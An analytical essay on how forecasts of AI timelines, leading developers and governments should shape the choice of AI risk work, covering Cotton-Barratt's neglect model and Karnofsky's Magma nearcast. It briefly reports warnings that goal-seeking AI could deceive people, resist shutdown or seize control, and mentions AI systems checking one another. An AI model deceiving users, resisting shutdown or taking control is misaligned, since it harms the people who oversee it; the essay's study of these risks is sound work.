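# Predicting which AI developers, training methods and governments will matter soon, and using the prediction to choose risk work

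## What has to be predicted, and why it affects the choice of work

Research and policy work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence takes months or years to have an effect, so the people who do it have to guess which companies, governments and techniques will matter by then. A researcher with two years of funding might have to choose between two projects. One would test a safety technique, such as a detector for answers in which a model deceives its user, on the models of today's leading companies. The other would study a problem that any advanced AI would pose, such as why a system with a goal might resist shutdown. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), speakers at a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025 warned that a system built to reach goals in a competitive setting could deceive people or avoid shutdown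 if doing so helped it to keep running. Their warning would apply to a system from any company in any country.

The detector will help only if several predictions come true. The companies whose models the researcher tested must still be among the leaders when the danger comes, and their later models must resemble the earlier ones closely enough for the detector to work. Somebody inside a company also has to adopt it. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (December 2024), Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on planning for the early arrival of powerful AI, says outside researchers should multiply a project's importance by the probability that a company will use the result. His rough test is whether the company's staff would share the result on their internal chat.

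The shutdown project doesn't depend on most of these guesses, but it does depend on others. Its theory of goal-seeking systems has to fit the systems people eventually build, and someone needs time to turn the theory into a technique, which they may not have if the danger is two years away.

The detector is tailored work, whose value depends on particular companies, methods or officials continuing to matter. The shutdown project is broad work, which keeps most of its value whichever of them turn out to matter. The difference is one of degree. The Federation of American Scientists collected "no-regrets" actions for the US government, meaning steps that don't need a confident forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. One is building the government's own capacity to test AI systems, which is broad because officials could test anyone's model. Another is arranging to share information with frontier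 developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, but this would need rethinking if a government project took the lead.

### Four kinds of prediction

Tailored work can depend on a forecast about companies, countries, training methods or governing actors.

The value of lab advocacy depends on which companies lead. In a more recent post, Jurkovic suggests that the median arrival date for superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may be early 2028. He therefore urges people without technical skills to consider persuading the leading companies to slow down or pause within six to twelve months. An advocate who spends that year winning the trust of one company's managers will have achieved little if another company takes the lead.

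Predictions about which countries will matter affect, for example, the choice of whether to help build a community of AI safety researchers in China. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor think this work looks more valuable if powerful AI is further off, because it would take a long time and because Chinese attitudes to safety are more likely to matter later, when Chinese developers have had time to catch up with or pass the American ones.

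A training method is the general way a model gains its abilities. Some people write detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready to use now, and MacAskill and Taylor judge such plans most valuable if AI arrives soon. If developers switch to a new training method, the techniques in a plan might no longer work.

Governing actors are the agencies, legislatures and office-holders that can constrain or direct AI development. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary evaluation of frontier models, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. Advice on how to run the evaluations is useful while the order stands, but a later president could revoke it. Risk work can also involve state lawmakers. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called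 on developers to agree on a common framework for pacing their work.

Any one of these forecasts can be wrong while the others are right. The same three companies might still lead in 2029 but train their models quite differently, or the training methods might stay the same while the US government takes over the companies that use them. Someone who says that "the landscape" is predictable is making at least four claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

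### How developers make a large language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and AI agents, consists mainly of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, software gives the model passages of human writing, has it predict the next fragment of each, and adjusts the weights to make the true continuation a little more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, and to do that well it has to learn a good deal about the world the text describes.

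A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so the developer trains it further. In one part of this training, people or other models compare answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. In another part, the model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training software strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This is reinforcement learning, and it can teach a model things that no person demonstrated.

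The training method affects risk as well as ability. MacAskill and Taylor suggest that the current method might be unusually safe, because a model pretrained on human text gains a deep understanding of human values that later training can build on. They contrast such a model with a system trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft, which would be much harder to teach what people want. If they are right, a safety technique that relies on this understanding depends on developers continuing to pretrain on human text.

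Some developers keep a model's finished weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run or alter these open-weight models.

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Google's newest model (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The order changes quickly. An Anthropic model was first when Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched its index on 27 October, and a Google model was first the next day (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the top one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December and the top American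 one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

### The argument for tailored work

Transformative AI means AI able to change civilisation as a whole. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written widely on catastrophic risks, gives some examples of the threshold in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026): AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, or that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the rate of technological progress. Other authors draw the line elsewhere. "Short timelines" is the usual name for the view, or the scenario, in which it comes within a few years. The case for fitting one's work closely to the present then runs as follows:

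1. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years.
2. If it does, little about the world will have changed by then.
3. So the companies, countries, training methods and governing actors that will matter are mostly the ones that matter now.
4. So work tailored to them is worth more, in that scenario, than work designed to suit any future.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, so events can support or contradict them. Some events already have, because people have been making such predictions for several years. Simeon Campos, for example, made predictions about companies in *AGI Timelines in Governance* in 2022. Premise 4 concerns priorities, because it compares the value of two kinds of work. Someone could accept every forecast in the first three premises and still reject the fourth, for instance because too many people are already doing the tailored work.

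Premise 2 has support from people who disagree about nearly everything that follows from it. Ord, who is sceptical of planning for short timelines alone, expects that if transformative AI arrived in 2028, there would be "the same major players, the same main technologies" and probably the same US president. MacAskill and Taylor describe a scenario in which AI systems do all AI research by the end of 2027. They think it very likely that one of the current American front-runners would then build transformative AI, in a world with no binding international agreement on it and limited use of AI by governments and by industries other than software.

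The same authors expect this to fade. In MacAskill and Taylor's 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance, and other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. Ord, writing nine years before 2035, notes that large language models did not exist nine years earlier. He adds that a burst financial bubble might remove the present leaders, and that American limits on chip exports might by 2035 have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Work done now for that world would lose value through what he calls nearsightedness, because people would be preparing for a danger whose form they cannot yet see.

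Premise 3 follows less closely from premise 2 than it seems to. The part of the world that someone's work depends on can change even if most of the rest stays the same. Jurkovic wrote at the end of 2024 that "the pieces are mostly all in place right now", and counted this as an advantage of planning for AI by 2027. But in his scenario for those three years, the US government locks down the AI companies in late 2026, with oversight close to nationalisation, and outside safety researchers probably become irrelevant soon after. Those changes would matter a great deal to a policy adviser or to the researcher with the detector. He has since moved his median date from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029, while standing by his recommendations. This is reasonable for general recommendations, such as having a plan for each year, but advice about which employer will have influence becomes less reliable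 with every year of delay.

Premise 4 also holds more strongly for some people than for others. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, argues that people who already work at frontier developers or in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they agree on how likely each timeline is. People already in those jobs can use knowledge of the present landscape immediately, whereas it will have changed by the time the students start work.

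### Arrival dates as a distribution

Premise 1 contains the word "may", and a good deal depends on how probable the arrival is. Forecasters express this as a probability distribution, spreading 100% over the possible arrival dates and giving more to the years they think are more likely. The mode of the distribution is the most likely single year, where the curve peaks. The median is the year by which the total probability reaches 50%, so AI is as likely to arrive before it as after.

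A forecast's most likely year and its median can be years apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On Ord's reading, it peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median is 2030. The middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The distribution is lopsided because such AI can arrive only a few years earlier than expected but can arrive decades later. So 2028 is the most likely year even though the AI probably won't arrive by then, and people who quote different years may not disagree. Ord's own distribution is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. It is wider, with a median of 2038 and a middle 80% that runs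 from 3 to 100 years away.

What the choice of work needs from such a curve is neither the median nor the mode. It is the share of probability that falls before today's companies, methods and officials stop mattering. Call that share *p*. Suppose tailored work does better than broad work by an amount *G* if AI arrives within that period, and worse by an amount *L* if it arrives later. Tailored work is then the better bet when

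*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*,

or, put another way, when *G* is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as large as *L*.

Kokotajlo's distribution gives 28% to the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and 35% to the next one. If the landscape stays recognisable only until January 2029, *p* is 0.28, and tailored work has to gain about 2.6 times as much in the early scenario as it loses in the later ones. If it stays recognisable until January 2033, *p* rises to 0.63 and the required ratio falls to about 0.6. The forecast of when AI will arrive is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how long the landscape stays recognisable. A policy adviser and a researcher could therefore agree on when AI will arrive and still be right to choose different work, since officials may change faster than training methods do.

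The other unknown is *L*. *The Game Board has been Flipped*, an essay from early 2025, argues that even a 30% chance of powerful AI within four years could justify making that scenario a top priority, partly because work aimed at it often sacrifices little in the longer scenarios, meaning that *L* is often small. Ord thinks that taking longer timelines seriously means being less enthusiastic about work tailored to the specifics of today's world. He lists harms that would persist after a wrong guess, such as compromising one's values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments.

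## Ord and Cotton-Barratt's calculation, 2014-2015

Ord described nearsightedness in July 2014, long before he wrote *Broad Timelines*. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, he asked whether an hour of work against human extinction and comparable catastrophes does more good now or decades later. His example was a researcher who thinks AI is the largest such risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that another risk was worse, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. In each case she would have done better to wait until she knew more, so other things being equal, work is worth more the later it is done.

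Ord didn't think other things were equal, and he gave four reasons for acting early. Changing course does more good the sooner it happens. Lasting skills and influence are more useful when gained early, because there is more time to use them. Some work also leads to more work. An hour spent recruiting people who recruit others might yield a hundred hours of work later, though only until the movement has reached most of those who would readily join. The last reason is serial depth, which means that some research has stages that must be done in order, just as a skyscraper is built one storey at a time. Ord was least sure of this reason, because the business examples he knew of spanned a couple of years at most.

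In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading researchers it was 2050, so most of the risk seemed to lie 25 to 35 years off. Ord's rough estimate was that, at that distance, specific research done immediately could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much. He recommended a decade weighted towards recruiting, training and setting priorities, followed by more research on particular risks. He thought some early research would still be worthwhile, mainly to find out whether a risk was credible or to win academic respect for the field.

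The tenfold figures are guesses, and they suit a danger known to be far off. If AI might come in 2020 or in 2060, nobody can simply wait until the danger is close.

### Deriving the value of one more researcher

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), by Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addressed that uncertainty the following year. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that only people already at work can prepare for AI that comes early, while many others will have the chance to prepare for AI that comes late. He compared "AI soon", within 20 years, with "AI later", 20 to 70 years away, and ignored the possibility that AI would take longer.

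His model starts with a problem of unknown difficulty. Assume that people solve it completely once their total effort reaches some threshold, and not before. In an earlier post, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt proposed spreading one's belief about the threshold evenly on a logarithmic scale, from the easiest plausible value *x* to the hardest plausible value *y*. The threshold is then as likely to lie between 100 and 200 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 2,000. The chance that a total effort of *r* is enough is

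*P*(*r*) = ln(*r*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*),

and one extra unit of effort raises that chance by the derivative,

1 / (*r* × ln(*y*/*x*)).

If the plausible range runs from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, each doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. A single researcher-year adds a hundred times as much to that chance when effort goes from 100 to 200 researcher-years as when it goes from 10,000 to 20,000, because the second doubling takes a hundred times as much work.

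Here *r* is all the effort the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution, including effort still to come. A person who starts on a problem in 2015 may be the only one working on it, but if thousands join her by 2070, her work will be a small part of the total.

Nearsightedness enters as a factor *n*, which measures how relevant present work will prove, compared with work done when AI is almost here. The logarithm of *y*/*x* matters less. If one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the comparison would change by a factor of two, so Cotton-Barratt dropped this term from his simple version. One more unit of work is then worth *n*/*r*, multiplied by the probability *p* of facing the problem at all. With S for soon and L for later,

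*v*(S)/*v*(L) = [*p*(S)/*p*(L)] × [*n*(S)/*n*(L)] × [*r*(L)/*r*(S)].

The last ratio is turned over because more effort makes each unit worth less. It measures how neglected the soon problem is.

### What the estimates gave

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at his institute for numbers. Eight estimated the probability ratio after a discussion, and their median was 0.22, equivalent to an 18% chance of AI soon against 82% for later. He had only five estimates for each of the other ratios, and those came without discussion. The median was 1.5 for relevance and 10 for neglect. Multiplying them gives

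0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

so an extra unit of work on the soon problem was worth about three times as much as a unit on the later one. At those odds, soon work has to be at least 4.5 times as valuable in its own scenario to break even, and the other two terms together made it 15 times as valuable.

This calculation assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted that, so he built a growth model with the opposite assumption, that work on each problem attracts more work and grows exponentially. If someone adds 1% to all the work ever done on a problem, the total stays 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% raises the chance of success by the same amount whatever the deadline. The value of a unit therefore depends on how large a share it is of *h*, the work done so far:

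*v*(S)/*v*(L) = [*p*(S)/*p*(L)] × [*h*(L)/*h*(S)].

The median of five estimates was that people had done three times as much work on the later problem. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that work on one scenario is not orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. He also leaned weakly towards more work on the scenario in which AI arrives soon, partly because he suspected that people avoid it for fear of looking silly. If they spend twenty years preparing for an outcome with a 1% chance, they will very probably seem to have wasted that time.

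### How much of the result comes from predictability

The companies, countries, training methods and officials of the near future may be easier to foresee than those of the 2050s. This advantage affects the model's result only through the relevance ratio *n*(S)/*n*(L), and the growth model omits it. The table varies each term across the range of estimates while holding the other two at their medians. Results above 1 favour work on scenarios where AI arrives soon.

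| Term | Lowest estimate | Result | Highest estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, *p*(S)/*p*(L) | 0.17 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 25.5 |
| Relevance, *n*(S)/*n*(L) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Neglect, *r*(L)/*r*(S) | 1.4 | 0.46 | 30 | 9.9 |

The calculation favours the soon scenario under every estimate of relevance, but not under the lowest estimate of neglect. If present work were equally relevant to both scenarios, the soon scenario would still come out ahead by a factor of 2.2. If both were to receive equal effort, the ratio would be 0.33, which favours the other scenario. Without a difference in neglect, predictability would justify choosing the soon scenario only if the relevance ratio exceeded 4.5, and the highest estimate anyone gave was 3.

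The 2015 calculation gives only limited support to the argument for tailored work. It favoured the early scenario mostly because few people would have time to prepare for it. That is a reason to do any work that would help in the early scenario, whether or not it is tailored to particular companies or officials.

The relevance ratio could be much higher for a shorter period. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" covered twenty years, and the present argument is about two or three. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how quickly funders should spend, using estimates of how fast past work loses its value. Cook guessed that influence over AI developers has a half-life of about 2.8 years, because the companies one influences may fall behind and new ones may appear. At that rate, influence gained today keeps about 61% of its value after two years but only 5%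 after twelve, a ratio of 12. For research on large language models, the guess was that 1% to 30% would still be useful if human-level AI did not arrive until 2050. If such research loses value at a constant rate, ten extra years reduce its value by a factor of between 1.5 and 5.

Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each number, and sometimes only five, so the 12 is not very reliable. But contacts at a company plausibly go out of date faster than research does. For someone trying to influence a company's managers, predictability may matter at least as much as neglect.

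In the discussion under *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt suggested that work for AI soon could include studying the most likely designs, finding ways to contain an AI, and collecting good data on human values in case machines could learn values easily. He warned that all of it could turn out useless. But developers now routinely train models on human judgements of their answers. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history built on 323 recorded events, traces that technique to safety research, including an influential 2017 paper. It counted 25 papers on the subject in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Ord had worried that mainstream researchers would do such work anyway, and in this case they did, although safety researchers helped develop the method first.

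The mathematical theory of idealised agents did worse. It was a main line of safety research in 2014, but according to the *Genealogy* it attracted little activity after 2021, and the institute most associated with it moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Foundational and strategic work together fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005-2013 to 6% in 2024-2026, though the percentages are rough because the earlier period has only nine events. The loss of interest doesn't prove the theory irrelevant, since the systems it was meant for may not exist yet.

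### Do returns follow the logarithm?

The advantage of working on a neglected problem depends on the rule that a unit of effort is worth 1/*r*. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that his conclusions depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns and could change if returns diminished at a different rate.

His earlier post describes a case that counts against prioritising the scenario in which AI arrives soon. Suppose part of a problem is predictable drudgery that always takes 1,000 units of effort, so that no smaller total can succeed. If AI arrives after people have put in only 500, one more unit achieves nothing. Work on that scenario would then be a poor choice even though it was badly neglected.

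Returns can also diminish more slowly than the logarithmic rule predicts. In a follow-up on whole fields of research, Cotton-Barratt simulated people working in parallel on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Under the logarithmic rule, doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the value of the next unit, but in the simulation it fell only by a factor of about 1.4. If returns declined that slowly throughout, ten times the effort would make a unit only about three times less valuable, and the 2015 result would drop from 3.3 to 1.0. He doubted that real fields behave this way, because new questions usually appear as old ones are answered, but he warned that the logarithmic rule may fail near the beginning of a field, which is where AI safety was. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of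 it at two institutes.

Drug development gives some support for steeply diminishing returns. In an OECD publication, Scannell reports that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It then rose modestly, partly because companies turned to rarer diseases, so a single curve doesn't describe the whole history.

Cook and Corlouer replaced the logarithm with an S-shaped curve, on which effort achieves a lot in the middle and little at either end. On their curve, the gain from a small increase in preparedness is proportional to *Q*(1 − *Q*), where *Q* is the chance of success. This is 0.0099 at *Q* = 1% and 0.25 at *Q* = 50%, about 25 times as much. If success were very unlikely with AI soon and about 50% likely with AI later, that difference could outweigh work on AI soon being ten times as neglected. Even so, when AI was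 likely to come soon, saving for later was only occasionally the best choice in their model. The best rate of spending on AI risk was generally 5% to 35% of funds a year, while they put actual spending at 3% at most.

The formula also leaves out the fact that some research steps must follow others. A thousand people working for one year and ten people working for a hundred years both count as 1,000 researcher-years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that current tools limit how much research effort can be productive at one time, because some steps have to wait for others. If safety research has the same limit, extra people can't fully make up for a short deadline, and the model overstates how much they would add to work on a problem that arrives soon.

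### Work that helps in both scenarios

Cotton-Barratt treated the two problems as independent and called this unrealistic, but wasn't sure in which direction it skewed the result. One link between the problems is the people who work on them. In their Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor observe that research aimed at short timelines builds a community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer.

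Overlap also changes the comparison between tailored and broad work. If a unit of work on the later problem is worth 1, a unit on the soon problem is worth 3.3 by the 2015 medians, with both values already weighted by probability. Suppose tailored work is worth 3.3 if AI comes soon and nothing otherwise. Broad work is worth 1 in the later scenario and a fraction *t* of the tailored value in the early one, for a total of 3.3*t* + 1. This total exceeds 3.3, making broad work the better choice, when *t* is above about 0.7.

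A government's capacity to test AI systems might meet that threshold, but a theory that needs ten years of development would not. If some of the tailored work remains useful later, for instance because the researchers it trained stay in the field, the threshold for broad work rises above 0.7.

### Is AI soon still neglected?

Far more people work on AI risk now. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. A commenter who was around in 2015 recalled at most 30 people doing comparable research then, and the author agreed that the post's figure of about 50 was too high. The 2025 count may be too low, because it relies on public information and guesses about how many staff at the big companies work on safety.

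This growth doesn't by itself overturn the 2015 result, because the ratio compares the total effort expected by an early date with the total expected by a later date. The number of technical safety staff has grown by about 21% a year. If all effort kept growing at that rate, the total accumulated by 2038 would be 1.21¹⁰, or 6.7, times the total by 2028. If growth stopped today, the ratio would be only 2.4. At that past growth rate, the field would have built up roughly five years' worth of its current annual effort so far, so it would have seven years' worth by 2028 and seventeen by 2038.

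Cotton-Barratt noted that one should average 1/*r*, not *r*, which gives extra weight to futures with little effort. If continued growth and no growth are equally likely, the neglect ratio is about 3.5, well below the 2015 figure of 10.

The result then depends on the forecast. Kokotajlo's distribution puts 28% on AI by January 2029, which gives odds of 0.39 on AI soon. Ord's puts about 10% on AI within three years, or odds of 0.11, though for a somewhat different threshold. With the old relevance ratio of 1.5, the result is 2.0 on Kokotajlo's numbers, which favours AI soon, and 0.6 on Ord's, which favours AI later. A relevance ratio of 3 would raise Ord's result to 1.2, which favours AI soon.

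Even a neglect ratio of 3.5 may overstate the case for working on AI that arrives soon, because *r* weights effort by its relevance. In 2014 one of the two main institutes worked mostly on broad strategy, and the other worked on a technical agenda that included little on deep learning, the approach behind today's models. By 2025 safety research on large language models and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, were among the largest categories of technical work. Much of that effort would count in full if AI arrived by 2028, but only in part if it arrived in 2038 by some other method.

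## Planning as if the world will stay much the same: Karnofsky's nearcast of 2022

Cotton-Barratt's model puts everything foreseeable about the near future into a single relevance ratio. It gives little help to someone who has decided to prepare for early AI and wants to know what to do. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a method for working that out in *AI strategy nearcasting* (August 2022). He suggested answering strategic questions by assuming that transformative AI (roughly, AI that dramatically speeds up science and technology) arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He called such an analysis a nearcast.

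An action can help on one theory of the danger and do harm on another. Persuading a leading company to slow down is useful if the main danger is reckless racing, but it may make things worse if the main danger is that a less careful rival builds advanced AI first. Karnofsky found it hard to choose between such theories while that AI might be any number of decades away.

The word "nearcast" comes from election "now-casts". In 2016 the polling site FiveThirtyEight published an estimate of who would win the US presidency if the country voted that day, and 270toWin's *FiveThirtyEight Now-Cast* (2016) preserves the final map. 270toWin also recorded FiveThirtyEight's two ordinary forecasts for 8 November, one based on polls alone and one that added the economy and historical data. A now-cast is easier than a forecast because it ignores whatever might change voters' minds before election day. Karnofsky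 thought imagining transformative AI arriving today was a bit much, so a nearcast allows for some changes.

Karnofsky gave three reasons for the method and called them all speculative. First, a nearcast gives people a starting point. Once they know what would help in a familiar world, they can ask which differences would change the answer. Second, it directs attention to scenarios that leave little time to react and take most people by surprise, where the few who have prepared can do the most good. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's argument from neglect. Third, people can repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how the recommendations change.

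Karnofsky doubted that repeating nearcasts would create a good feedback loop, but thought that any feedback loop was hard to come by in this field. Jurkovic's December 2024 plan for AI within three years is effectively a nearcast, though it isn't called one, and it allows a rough comparison with Karnofsky's from 2022. In Jurkovic's scenario, the US government locks down the AI companies, an event with no equivalent in Karnofsky's. The comparison shows at least that the government had become harder to leave out of such scenarios by late 2024.

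### The Magma scenario

Karnofsky borrowed his main character, an imaginary company called Magma, from a colleague. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, described how Magma trains a model that can automate scientific research, and argued that such a model would more likely than not seize control if companies raced ahead and took only obvious precautions. Karnofsky kept many of her assumptions. His nearcast has five main ones:

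1. The analysis follows one leading company, Magma.
2. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI soon, say within a year, and they haven't already built it without noticing.
3. Magma uses "human feedback on diverse tasks". Roughly, people give the model a thumbs up or a thumbs down on many kinds of work, and training makes the approved behaviour more likely.
4. Magma can deploy a system 6 to 24 months later than it otherwise would, for the sake of safety, without a rival deploying a similar but less safe one in the meantime. Magma may have a large lead, or its closest rivals may be about as cautious as it is.
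5. Little else has changed. Models still learn by trial and error, and nobody can say much about what happens inside them. AI has many new commercial uses, but it can't fully automate science, the economy is growing by less than 30% a year, and AI can't give anyone a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Four days later, Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) used the scenario to work out what Magma should do. If Magma deploys its model, the model may try to take control, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If Magma holds back, a less careful company may deploy something worse, which he calls inaction risk. He proposed that Magma use its extra months to test its systems, train them to be honest and to accept correction or shutdown, and have AI systems check one another. Systems that seemed safe enough could then help with research on how to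 make stronger ones safe.

Almost all of the plan depends on the delay. Some of it is broad work, since people would want any powerful AI to be honest and accept shutdown. Karnofsky's techniques for keeping training from rewarding deception are more tailored, because they suit models that learn from a supervisor's feedback.

### The assumptions in December 2026

Karnofsky assumed these things to see what would follow from them. He wasn't predicting them, so later events can't prove him right or wrong the way they can with the forecasts that people have since scored. But those events can show whether his advice would suit a company in Magma's position now, more than four years later and after ChatGPT's launch.

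The training assumption still holds if one uses Cotra's wider definition. Developers still train models by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, but automatic checkers, rather than people, now give much of the reward. Cotra defined the method as reinforcement learning on human feedback "and other metrics of performance", and the *Appendices* to her essay mention "automated rewards". Training has changed in other ways since 2022, and whether a given safety technique still works depends on those details.

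Economic growth is also well below Karnofsky's limit of 30%, which was about ten times the global growth rate when he wrote. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualised growth at 3.4%, and Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported that a later estimate raised it to 4.3%. One quarter in one country is only a rough comparison, but the gap is wide. The United States had grown almost as fast, at 4%, in the second quarter of 2025.

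AI's effect is easier to see in investment figures. According to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026), business investment grew at a 12.7% annual rate in the third quarter and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%, while data centres crowded out home building. According to a note introducing Rosenfeld's *A personal letter on transformative AI*, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reportedly reached $45 billion by about mid-May 2026, up from $9 billion in December 2025. These figures fit the nearcast's assumption of many new commercial uses and "perhaps substantial economic impact", but that wording is so loose that much slower growth in 2026 would have fitted too.

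It is harder to judge whether people still can't say much about what happens inside a model, because the large amount of interpretability research doesn't show how much of a model researchers now understand.

Nobody can yet judge whether transformative AI is about a year away. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern" and hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes agents that take on complex tasks and speed up experiments across the company's research teams. March 2028 is 15 months from December 2026, which is close to Karnofsky's year. But a company's target is not in itself good reason to believe that transformative AI is that close, and automating AI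 research is a narrower achievement than automating science. Forecasters also disagree, with Jurkovic giving much earlier dates than Ord.

Karnofsky wrote about one company "purely for convenience" and said he would give the others largely the same advice, so the existence of three leading companies doesn't by itself count against the nearcast. But these companies are close together, and even the best open-weight model is only about three months behind them, which counts against the assumption about delay. If Magma were one of them and held its best system back for six months, a rival would probably release something similar well before then.

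A company may have a longer lead internally than rankings of released models show. Magma could also get its extra months if its rivals were equally willing to wait. But the state lawmakers appealed in September for a common pace, which suggests that developers hadn't agreed on one. The room to delay looks like the least secure of the five assumptions, so someone using Karnofsky's plan today would need a version that takes weeks, or one that includes an agreement among the leading companies.

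### Reservations about the method

Karnofsky himself raised several objections to nearcasting. People are arguably quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and most of humanity's impressive knowledge has relied on observation and experiment, which a nearcast can't use. He also expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly" in some respects with hindsight. He replied that the evidence that people are bad at this is not very strong, partly because earlier futurists rarely did things that good forecasters now do, such as putting probabilities on their predictions. He also thought the stakes were so high that even a little more clarity would be worth a lot.

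A commenter under the post argued that the name "nearcasting" gives the method undeserved credibility because it resembles "now-casting", which, unlike nearcasting, has a record of success and decent feedback loops. The commenter suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead.

Economic nowcasts have such a track record. The Atlanta Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, runs a model called GDPNow, which estimates US GDP growth for the current quarter before the official figure comes out. Between 2011 and 2022, its final estimates missed the first official figure by an average of 0.82 percentage points. On 30 April 2026, the Atlanta Fed (2026) reported that first-quarter growth was 2.0%, 0.8 points above the model's last estimate. Users of GDPNow therefore know how far to trust it. A nearcast has no release date on which anyone can check it.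 If transformative AI arrives, people will be able to check the nearcast once, but too late to improve the plan.

The commenter seems right about the name, but the objection is weaker against the method. Election now-casts have a similar problem, since nobody votes until polling day. People use scenario planning to find out what they would need in a given situation, so a scenario can be useful even if it has only a modest chance of coming true. The missing record matters more when someone treats the scenario as likely and chooses a career on that basis.

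The assumptions are also in tension. If transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks much as it did, the transition has to be extremely fast. Karnofsky acknowledged this as a key way reality would probably differ from his scenario. He expected a much faster transition than most people imagine, though not quite that fast. The similar scenario in Cotra's essay was not her main expectation either. She often imagined it happening in the late 2020s, but thought it more likely that progress would be slower and that companies would keep improving deployed models over many years. In 2022 she put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%. Both still thought the scenario worth studying, because the sooner such AI comes, the more likely it is to come in roughly this way.

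Karnofsky thought part of the skill was judging which details are too specific to predict. People can predict that the world will warm over the coming decades, but not whether it will rain on a particular day a few weeks away. He trusted predictions about what technology will make possible more than predictions about which products people will use, because the latter depend on regulation and markets. By that standard, guessing which company or official will have influence is riskier than guessing what models will be able to do.

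### How quickly a detailed plan goes out of date

Invented numbers can show the cost of relying on several details at once. Suppose a plan works only if developers keep the same training method, the same company keeps its lead and the same officials stay in their posts. Suppose also that the chances of these lasting any given year are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If they change independently, all three last one year with probability

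0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

They last two years with probability 0.504², or about 0.25, and nine years with probability 0.504⁹, or about 0.002. A plan that needs only the training method to last has a 0.81 chance over two years and a 0.39 chance over nine. If AI arrives in two years, the detailed plan has to do about 3.2 times as much good when it works to be the better choice. If AI arrives in nine, it has to do about 185 times as much.

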